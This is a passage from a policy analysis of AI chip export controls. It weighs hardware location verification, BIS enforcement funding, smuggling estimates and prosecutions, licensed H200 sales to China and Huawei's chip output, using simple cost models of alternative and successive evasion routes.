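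Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracks the locations of AI chips in its own data centers. This is good evidence that a company can track large numbers of chips, but much weaker evidence that tracking would work against smugglers, because Google has no reason to falsify the locations of its own chips.

Foster has since said that Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could implement the act's requirements. He said this in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on November 12, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm this.

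Foster is a physicist who has designed chips, as he noted in a statement that the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats released when the sponsors introduced the bill. He is therefore unlikely to have misunderstood the answer, but he has a stake in the bill, and his account is the only one available. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", which is more cautious than the answer Foster remembers.

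Nvidia's own actions soon made the private conversation less important. In December 2025, the company had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia now presents the software as a way to verify the location and identity of products for export compliance, and that it already monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

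Location checks therefore seem feasible for customers who cooperate. But Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement, and the checks have limited accuracy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but not one data center from another across town.

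Dishonest customers are the harder problem. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* observed that an earlier draft of the act did not specify how to verify a chip's location once its owner had compromised its secure hardware, or what would happen to users who sent false signals. The June text lets Commerce require reports of such tampering but sets no minimum level of tamper resistance.

### New vulnerabilities and lost trust

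A mechanism that can stop a chip gives attackers a new target. Petrie acknowledges that anyone who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable all the chips that depended on them, and suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places. A broken connection could also stop honest customers from working, so Petrie would make licenses last for days. These risks are serious for a license lock but much smaller for a location check that only reports, because a fault in the reporting need not stop the chip. Badly written software could still give intruders a way in. The act's sponsors have left locks aside for now, and the June text requires Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms.

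Foreign customers may also dislike buying chips subject to US government control. CSIS warns that badly designed measures could erode the trust that America's position in the chip market depends on. CNAS replies that such chips need neither secret monitoring nor back doors. Its approach would let users prove specific facts about their computing without handing over sensitive data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) argues that the bill's drafters took care to keep the burden on American companies small.

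Buyers' reactions will probably depend on what they get in return. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new remote-access rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks. But he said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped customers get approval for their chips. The June text allows for such an exchange, since Commerce's first report to Congress must include any recommendations for relaxing export rules on chips that carry a mechanism.

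## The case for putting enforcement first

Stronger tamper resistance would do little against today's smugglers, who mostly handle chips with no mechanism to defeat, whereas an investigator hired this year can start on existing cases. People who would put enforcement first conclude that the government should fund investigators and export officers abroad and increase penalties now, and that tamper resistance can wait until smuggling is expensive enough to make tampering attractive.

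Few advocates argue outright for putting enforcement first. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress in April to fund a large increase for BIS. CNAS has also called for a larger BIS budget, but it wants chipmakers to add location checks in software too. The dispute is mostly about what to do first, which depends on how much smuggling there is, how little BIS spends on stopping it, and whether spending more would raise smugglers' costs.

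### Estimates of smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10% of the AI training compute China acquired that year, though the full range is 1% to 40%.

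CNAS modeled two ways of smuggling AI chips. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large quantities directly from server builders or chipmakers, and re-export some of the chips. Nobody knows how many fronts there are or how much each one orders, so CNAS repeatedly drew these numbers at random from ranges based, where possible, on real cases. Adding up the chips each time gave a spread of possible totals.

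The result's accuracy depends on the cases used to produce it, most of which came from journalists, who are more likely to hear about large deals than small ones. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' reported stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

Newer estimates are higher. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At about $34,000 a chip, the gap would amount to some 95,000 chips. The gap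 is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because the two countries' figures could also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

Chinese companies get AI compute by renting chips abroad as well as through smuggling. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Grunewald helped build the CNAS model, so this estimate is not fully independent of CNAS's. The distinction matters for an enforcement budget because renting overseas chips to Chinese companies was generally legal until the remote-access rule of November 2026, and investigators can't prosecute a lawful rental.

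### What BIS has to work with

CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. That is about 1.6 times the $86 million that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) lists for enforcement in fiscal 2024. CNAS gives the annual enforcement budget as $55 million, which would make the profits more than double, but it appears to have counted only the $54.7 million that was defense-related. The budget doesn't need to match the profits, since one successful investigation can end a scheme worth many times what the investigation cost.

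The budget has grown since then, and BIS wants it to grow much faster.

| Fiscal year | BIS total | Enforcement | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
| 2025 | $191 million | About $86 million, if BIS kept the 2024 split | No separate figure |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| 2027, as requested | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |

The 2026 total, which comes from the House Appropriations Committee, was 23% more than the year before but well short of the $303 million BIS had requested. For 2027, the House committee would provide the full $450 million, while the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) put $414 million in its text of November 12. The enforcement figures for 2026 and 2027 are from the July testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress that enforcement resources were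 "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

The workload figures support the complaint. In 2025 each BIS field agent handled 23 cases on average, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents working on similar matters. BIS expected 193 more agents to bring its average down to that range. It had about 150 investigators at the time, so the same cases would have come to roughly 10 each, and any growth in smuggling would have pushed the average back up. Congress paid for only part of that increase in agents. The 2027 budget request includes 290 more agents and 57 people to find leads and prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

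BIS had even fewer people abroad. Its export control officers are special agents posted to embassies and consulates. They check that buyers are genuine before BIS approves a license, and they inspect goods after shipment. BIS's undated web page *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven officer positions and an analyst in Ottawa. Two officers in Beijing cover China and South Korea, and two in Frankfurt cover the European Union and Switzerland. There is one each in Hong Kong (which also covers Japan and Taiwan), New Delhi (India and Pakistan), Dubai (the United Arab Emirates, Israel and Malta), Istanbul (Turkey), Singapore (also Malaysia and Australia), Helsinki and Taipei.

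*House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that dozens of countries had no export control officer. Dorsey's Heritage Foundation commentary, *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* (2025), notes that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Most of the large smuggling cases run through that region. BIS completed more than 1,440 checks on buyers in 60 countries in one year, but these covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to chemicals. By July 2026, BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad, and the 2027 budget request would raise that to 65.

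Enforcement is cheap compared with hardening chips. The entire 2027 enforcement budget request is less than a sixth of the $2 billion that security measures would cost for a million chips at Aarne and Petrie's illustrative 5%. But chipmakers and their customers would pay for most of the hardening, while Congress has to approve the enforcement budget every year.

### The main cases

American prosecutors have brought a series of AI chip cases since 2025, and in most of them the charges are still unproven. The Megaspeed entry shows the value of everything the company bought, not just what officials suspect it of smuggling.

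| Case | Value | Alleged conduct | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | At least $4.6 billion in purchases | Sending some of its chips on to China | Under investigation; the company denies smuggling |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | About $2.5 billion | Diverting servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia | One guilty plea; a co-founder denies the charges |
| Greg Lui, October 2026 | More than $300 million | Smuggling servers with false paperwork through third countries | Arrested and indicted |
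| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160 million | Exporting chips, or trying to, with false labels and stand-in buyers | One guilty plea; others charged |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | Nearly $4 million received from China | Buying chips through a front company with fake contracts | Four people charged |
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | About $1 million from one Chinese company, plus other payments | Routing chips through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Two people charged |

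Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes the three smallest cases as they stood in January 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the charges against Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. In the announcement, an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government.

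Super Micro, an American company, builds servers around Nvidia chips. In October 2026 a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges against him (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The court has moved his trial from November to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

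Liaw's indictment also helped the rival approach. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave new urgency to the effort to make chipmakers do more to combat smuggling.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but could not locate the other 50,000.

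Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Jensen Huang has said it counted every one. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia had told officials it visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed categorically denies.

In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations calls Huang's December 3 Senate testimony evasive on the number of chips sent to Megaspeed. McGuire reports that a new Singaporean entity took over Megaspeed in November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they operate. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and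 had never run a data center. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a license, because the rules do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. BIS would have had to rewrite the rule to close that gap, because more investigators would not have closed it.

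### Warning signs in public records

Much of what investigators look for was visible before the arrests. Janford Realtor had no legitimate role in the chip industry. ALX Solutions was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips it later shipped, and it failed a BIS check in Singapore. In the Super Micro case, a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred, a mismatch that an analyst could have noticed from Washington.

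C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, has already used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. If an outside group can find such leads in public and commercial records, a few dozen additional government analysts could probably find many more, since they also have export filings and intelligence.

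Some of CNAS's proposals would produce leads at even lower cost. BIS could use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled AI chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. Congress could also pay people who report violations, since an employee who helps relabel a shipment knows more about it than an officer who visits the warehouse months later. A similar program for securities fraud pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties, and their reports have contributed to at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011.

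The best argument for hiring more agents is that current agents already have more leads than they can handle. Additional leads would put smugglers at greater risk only if someone investigated them. The first new agents should achieve more than later ones, who will be working on weaker leads.

### The resale premium

The price of smuggled chips in China could show how much difference enforcement makes, without relying on officials' own views of their effectiveness. If a chip that costs $40,000 elsewhere sells for $52,000 in China, getting it through smugglers costs the buyer at least $12,000 extra.

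There is little public evidence on this premium. CNAS reports a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip, but that price includes the rest of the server, so estimating the premium would require the lawful price of the same server at the same time. CNAS also cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* article headlined "Nvidia's AI Chips are Cheaper to Rent in China Than US". Low rents suggest that any premium was small then, unless idle data centers or cheaper electricity offset it.

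Even a reliable estimate of the premium would be hard to interpret, because scarcity raises the premium as well as enforcement does. Suppose $5,000 of the $12,000 premium covers the smuggler's expenses and risk, and the other $7,000 is profit the smuggler can earn because chips are scarce. If Chinese demand grew, the premium might rise to $20,000 even if BIS hired no more agents. If more smugglers began competing, it might fall to $5,000 even though enforcement had not weakened.

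The route cost includes the whole premium because the buyer pays all of it, but only the part that enforcement causes is a return on the enforcement budget. That part includes some of the premium due to scarcity, since arrests and seizures reduce the number of chips for sale. An analyst could better estimate the effect of enforcement by comparing prices shortly before and after a large arrest, when demand has had little time to change.

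### Penalties and the chance of detection

Kessler told Congress that the total penalties BIS imposed rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that by July 2026 BIS had already doubled the previous year's administrative penalties.

However, none of the largest settlements he listed involved AI chip smuggling. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, Cadence paid a $95 million penalty over chip design software, and Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over microelectronics and automotive software. These are established companies with money and reputations to lose. Large fines may make such companies, including server builders, more careful about their customers, but a shell company that cost a few thousand dollars to set up can simply close.

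Higher penalties do little when investigators rarely catch smugglers. In an invented example, a smuggler makes $5 million on 1,000 chips and would lose $50 million if caught, counting fines, seized property and the cost of prison. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected loss is $2.5 million, so the shipment is worth the risk. Adding $10 million to the penalty increases the expected loss by only $500,000. If the chance of detection were 1%, the same increase would add $100,000.

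Doubling the chance of detection from 5% to 10% would eliminate the smuggler's expected profit. Doubling the penalty would do the same, but only if the smuggler could pay it and an American court could reach the money. Detection also exposes suppliers and customers, who may be easier to prosecute.

The requested budget would more than double the number of enforcement positions and cost $179 million more a year. If the chance of detection also doubled, smuggling would cost $2,500 more per chip in this example. The 450,000 estimate implies that smugglers move about 225,000 chips a year, so the extra spending would be about $800 per smuggled chip even if BIS spent all of it on AI chips. That looks worthwhile, but nobody knows whether doubling the staff would double the chance of detection, and there would be no further gain once smuggling cost more than the next cheapest route.

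Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS says each agent has brought in an average of more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. But a few very large cases dominate that average, such as the $1.19 billion penalty against the Chinese company ZTE in 2018. In fiscal 2024, civil penalties and criminal fines came to about $11.5 million, or roughly $77,000 per investigator. An agency that had to cover its costs would also have a reason to pursue rich companies over smugglers with few assets, even when the smugglers were doing more harm.

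Prevention may be weakening. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. A supplier who recognizes a front company can refuse the order before any chips ship, whereas a fine comes years after the chips have reached China.

The growing number of prosecutions doesn't show what share of smuggling the government catches, because it can rise either when agents catch more of the smugglers or when there are more smugglers to catch. 450,000 smuggled chips would be worth about $15 billion at $34,000 each, roughly the average price Megaspeed paid. The Super Micro, Lui and Gatekeeper cases together come to about $3 billion, or 20% of that, and the share falls to 3% without Super Micro. This comparison is rough because the periods don't match exactly, the values include whole servers, and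 much of the conduct is still only alleged. In the Super Micro case, the largest, prosecutors brought charges after the servers had allegedly gone to China, so even a conviction would not take that compute away from its users.

BIS could measure the chance of detection better by checking some buyers at random. It now chooses many of its checks on suspicion, so the share that fail isn't a good estimate of the share among all buyers. If officers visited 200 randomly chosen shipments and could not account for the chips in 10 of them, about 5% of all shipments would be missing, give or take 3 percentage points. The true figure could be higher, because some buyers would move the chips after the visit, as the smuggler in Malaysia did. But by repeating these checks every year, BIS could find out whether more agents were reducing smuggling or only prosecuting more of it.

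## The case that home-made chips and licensed sales limit what either can do

When Huawei sells a Chinese-made chip to a Chinese company, there is no export for BIS to investigate and no American security mechanism to defeat. Nvidia chips can also reach China lawfully if the US government licenses the sale. Both routes limit what hardware security and enforcement can achieve, because a buyer who finds smuggling, renting and tampering too expensive can buy Chinese-made or licensed chips instead.

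### The fixed route in the minimum formula

A fixed route is one whose cost the enforcing government cannot raise, or chooses not to. Let f be the cost of the cheapest fixed route, and m the cost of the cheapest route that the government can still make more expensive. The buyer pays

C = min(m, f)

Spending on controls raises C only until m reaches f. After that, the buyer switches to the fixed route and pays f, however much the government spends on locks or investigators. In the earlier example, where home-made chips cost 12, the government can usefully add at most 17 to the combined cost of the other three routes. Adding that much would still shut out any buyer who valued the compute at less than 12.

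The home-made chip route is also only partly fixed. Neither hardening Nvidia's chips nor arresting people who smuggle them changes Huawei's costs. But Chinese factories still need foreign equipment, and the United States restricts its sale. Investigators who stop illegal equipment sales can therefore raise f, while tamper resistance in American chips cannot.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to review applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China under a presumption of denial, so it normally refused them. After a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. On January 15, 2026, BIS switched to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing power, below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and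 AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

The main conditions for case-by-case review are:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- The computing power of a given model shipped to China and Macau must not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The chips must not be for military, intelligence or weapons use, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep such users from getting remote access.
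- An independent American laboratory must check every shipment, though it may test only a sample.

Exporters must also list the buyer's intended remote customers from China and seven other countries. None of the conditions requires a mechanism on the chip, so after delivery BIS depends on the buyer's promises and whatever checks it can make in China.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to the United States first, where the government collected a 25% tariff. BIS still presumes denial for a Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data center in a country such as Malaysia.

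### How many H200s arrived

The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips shipped at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, ByteDance and Tencent each had about 10,000 chips, although the United States had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

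By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland to protect demand for domestic ones, and told them they could ship to Hong Kong. That satisfied both governments, because BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China, but it lies outside China's customs border. About 600,000 H200s were waiting there in early November, according to two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

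That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending October 25. At $34,000 a chip, roughly the average Megaspeed paid, that comes to about 70,000 chips. Kessler had described exports before mid-July as minimal. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the two people overstated it.

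On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Faisal's report that licensed sales were continuing in December may therefore refer to the policy, which still allows them, or to other chips.

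### How a licensed sale lowers the cap

While licensed sales last, they can lower f. Suppose a chip's lawful price is $40,000 and the buyer pays the whole 25% tariff, or $10,000. Ignoring delays and other costs, a licensed purchase costs 10 in the units of the worked example, so f falls from 12 to 10. The government can usefully add only 11 to the cost of the other routes, 7 for renting and 4 for smuggling. Hardening adds nothing useful, because tampering already costs 10. If the tariff were 5%, f would be 2, less than the cost of renting, and spending on the other routes would achieve nothing.

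So far, licensed sales have been too small to have this effect. AsiaOne's source said that at the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. This is one person's account of asking prices, but few buyers would consider paying so much if they could get all the H200s they wanted for the lawful price plus a tariff. A licensed sale lowers the cap only for the chips that arrive, and only for buyers who can get a license. A Chinese military laboratory cannot get one, so its cheapest fixed route is still home-made chips.

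Weaker chips may matter more. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Each card costs about $12,000 and is less powerful than an H200, but it may be good enough for much of the work of running trained models.

The case for such sales is that they keep Chinese buyers dependent on American technology. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips gives Huawei less money and practice, which could make home-made chips a worse alternative later. Beijing seems to reason the same way. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, says Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). So a licensed sale may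 lower f now and raise it later, though nobody has measured either effect.

Policy can also change much faster than hardware. The H200 went from presumed denial to licensed shipments and then to a halt within a year. In November, BIS restricted remote access, which it had left open for years. Data centers that supply Chinese-headquartered companies with no more than 12 million TPP still don't need a license under that provision, though Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centers count together. The threshold equals about 570 chips at the January rule's limit of 21,000 TPP each, so small-scale renting remains partly open. Congress can adjust an enforcement budget each year as such routes open and close. Engineers have to decide how much to harden a chip that may be in use until 2031, so they would be unwise to design it around this year's license policy.

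### Chinese chip supply

Home-made chips limit the controls only if China can make enough of them. Somala and Bye (2026) give the best current estimate in Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* They expect Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh that of the B300. Multiplying the number of chips by their performance, they conclude that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei that year.

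Huawei is expected to remain around four years behind until 2030. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because export controls deny it the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Chinese replacements probably won't arrive until after 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate with larger chips, simpler arithmetic and systems that link 8,192 chips.

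The estimate covers only Huawei. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites figures from the market researcher IDC showing that the next four Chinese suppliers together had 19% of the market in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of Huawei's share. If their chips were as good as Huawei's, the gap between Chinese suppliers and Nvidia would be about 15 times, not 25. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in those six months, by IDC's count, so it would have to ship more than 900,000 in the second half to match its estimated output for the year. That would be fast growth, but its first-half shipments were already almost twice those of the same months in 2025.

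A count of computing power also leaves out software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. They can train on domestic chips if they have to, but it costs more. The comparison also shows only how far apart the two producers are, not how much compute Chinese companies have, because most of Nvidia's output goes to customers outside China.

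### Chatham House's argument

The British foreign policy institute Chatham House doubts that chip controls would achieve much even if the government enforced them well. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) argues that export controls alone "will largely fail" to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time. It says the controls rest on the outdated idea that whoever has the best chips will advance fastest.

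Chatham House argues in part that demand for AI makes smuggling lucrative and enforcement difficult. This is as much a reason to enforce the rules better as to expect less of them, especially when BIS has had so few agents. A more serious objection is that developers increasingly improve AI through better algorithms and model designs, not only through more computing power. Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. The think tank attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data, not to the most advanced chips.

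Better algorithms weaken the controls. If a developer can train the same model on 10,000 chips instead of 50,000, an extra cost of $12,000 per chip adds $120 million instead of $600 million. The same improvement lets a limited supply of Huawei chips train five times as many models. But American developers can use the same methods on more and better chips. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and those companies still seem to want the best hardware. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's restricted Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China. If that is right, better algorithms have not replaced advanced chips for the strongest Chinese developers.

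Chatham House also argues that the race depends increasingly on how quickly a country puts AI to use, and that smaller models are often enough for this. Consistent with this, Chinese officials reportedly planned to let companies buy limited numbers of H200 chips for training while preferring Chinese processors for running models. Controls on advanced chips would do least to slow the running of models, because home-made chips can already handle much of it.

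Chatham House proposes several layers of control rather than chip controls alone: limits on the compute available for training powerful AI, restrictions on who can query a model and how much, and identity checks on cloud customers. Allies would have to coordinate these so that buyers could not exploit gaps between countries. A buyer would find it harder to get around all the layers than one or two. But restrictions on foreign models and cloud services would not reach a Chinese company running its own model on Huawei chips in China, so home-made chips limit these measures too.

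### When the remaining gap is worth defending

Supporters of the controls reply that having worse or fewer chips is still a handicap. The Council on Foreign Relations argued in 2025 that the best American chips were about five times more powerful than Huawei's and would likely be seventeen times more powerful by 2027. Somala and Bye expect a steadier lag of four years. On either forecast, a Chinese developer who can use only home-made chips gets much less compute than an American competitor.

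The reply is right as long as the other routes are cheaper than the fixed one. In that case, raising m to f would force buyers to accept the handicap, which they can now avoid by renting or smuggling better chips. The reply is therefore a reason to spend up to the cap, but not beyond it.

Limiting China's access to chips works better for some aims than for others. If the United States wants to stay well ahead in total computing power, a gap of 15 or 25 times is a large advantage, even if China makes some chips of its own. If it wants to deny China a particular capability, the gap matters only while that capability needs more compute than China can assemble. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to up to about 750,000 H100s, assuming every chip matches the Ascend 950. The largest training systems have more than 100,000 accelerators, so by arithmetic alone China could build several of that size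 if it left fewer chips for other users. A smaller military or surveillance system would need a tiny fraction of Huawei's output.

The gap also depends on what chips Washington lets China buy. If all ten approved companies had the allowance reported for ByteDance and Tencent, they could buy 1 million H200s, each with about the computing power of an H100. If all of them were delivered, they would add more compute to China's supply than Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, will make this year.

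## Whether chip security and enforcement multiply, add to or replace each other

Domestically made chips and licensed sales limit how far a government can usefully raise the cost of the other routes. Below that limit, the government must still decide whether to strengthen chip security and enforcement together or rely mainly on one. The better choice depends on whether they are complements, each worth more when there is more of the other, or substitutes, where more of one reduces the other's value or can replace it. They can be either, depending on what a buyer has to do to get a working chip and what the mechanism in the chip does.

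### Alternatives and steps

Schneier's *Attack Trees* calculates the cost of an attack as the cost of the cheapest method when the attacker can choose between several, and as the total cost of the steps when the attacker has to complete all of them.

A buyer who can either smuggle an ungoverned chip or tamper with a lawfully held governed one will choose the cheaper method, so the minimum formula applies. Suppose each method costs $6,000 more than the lawful price, and every other route costs at least $10,000 more. If the government raises the extra cost of only one method to $10,000, the buyer uses the other and still pays $6,000 extra. If it raises both, the buyer pays $10,000 extra. Chip security and enforcement are extreme complements in this situation, because neither raises the buyer's cost without the other.

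Even so, the government doesn't always need to spend on both. In the earlier example, where smuggling costs 6 and tampering costs 10, enforcement has to raise the cost of smuggling to 10 before hardening is of any use.

The calculation changes if every chip on the market is governed. A buyer who can't get one lawfully then has to smuggle it and also tamper with it. If smuggling costs s and tampering costs t, the buyer pays

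s + t = 6 + 10 = 16

Adding 1 to either step brings the total to 17, so the government can choose whichever is cheaper. Strong chip security can make up for weak border enforcement, and vice versa.

Each measure also makes the other less valuable when the buyer can get chips another way. If home-made chips cost 12, the buyer will never pay 16, and raising the combined cost of smuggling and tampering above 12 has no further effect. If tampering costs 10, smuggling only has to cost 2 to reach that limit. If tampering alone cost 12, making governed chips harder to smuggle would add nothing to this buyer's costs.

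The sum applies only to buyers who must both smuggle chips and defeat their security. A company that can lawfully hold governed chips in its own country doesn't need to smuggle them, so it pays only the 10 for defeating their security. Border enforcement doesn't affect this company, and only a more tamper-resistant chip or an inspector can raise its costs.

### Steps that several routes share

Real networks of routes combine alternative paths with successive steps. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) models a defender with a fixed budget who protects such a computer network. The attacker moves through it step by step, taking the path most likely to succeed. In the simplest version of the model, if the defender spends x on a step, the attacker gets past it with probability e^(−x).

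On a single path, only the total spent matters, however the defender divides it between the steps, because the probabilities multiply and so their exponents add. If there are several separate and equally easy paths, the defender should spend the same amount on each. But if all the paths pass through one step, the defender does best to spend everything there.

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker must get through an entry step, then either of two branches, then a final step. With a budget of 2, a defender who spends it all on the entry step lowers the attacker's chance of success to e^(−2), or 14%. Splitting the budget evenly between the branches lowers it only to e^(−1), or 37%, because the attacker needs to get through only one branch.

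The first sale is the closest thing to a shared step for AI chips. Smuggling, diversion and tampering all begin when somebody buys a chip from a manufacturer or reseller, and a foreign data center that rents out computing power has to buy its chips too. Checks on first buyers can therefore make several routes more expensive at once, but they don't affect chips made in China or chips that have already been sold.

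Abdallah and colleagues also model a defender who overestimates small probabilities and underestimates large ones, as people tend to do. This defender moves money from the shared step, where it is best spent, to the branches. With a fairly strong bias, a third of the budget goes to the branches, and the attacker's chance of success rises from 14% to 19%.

### When the steps multiply

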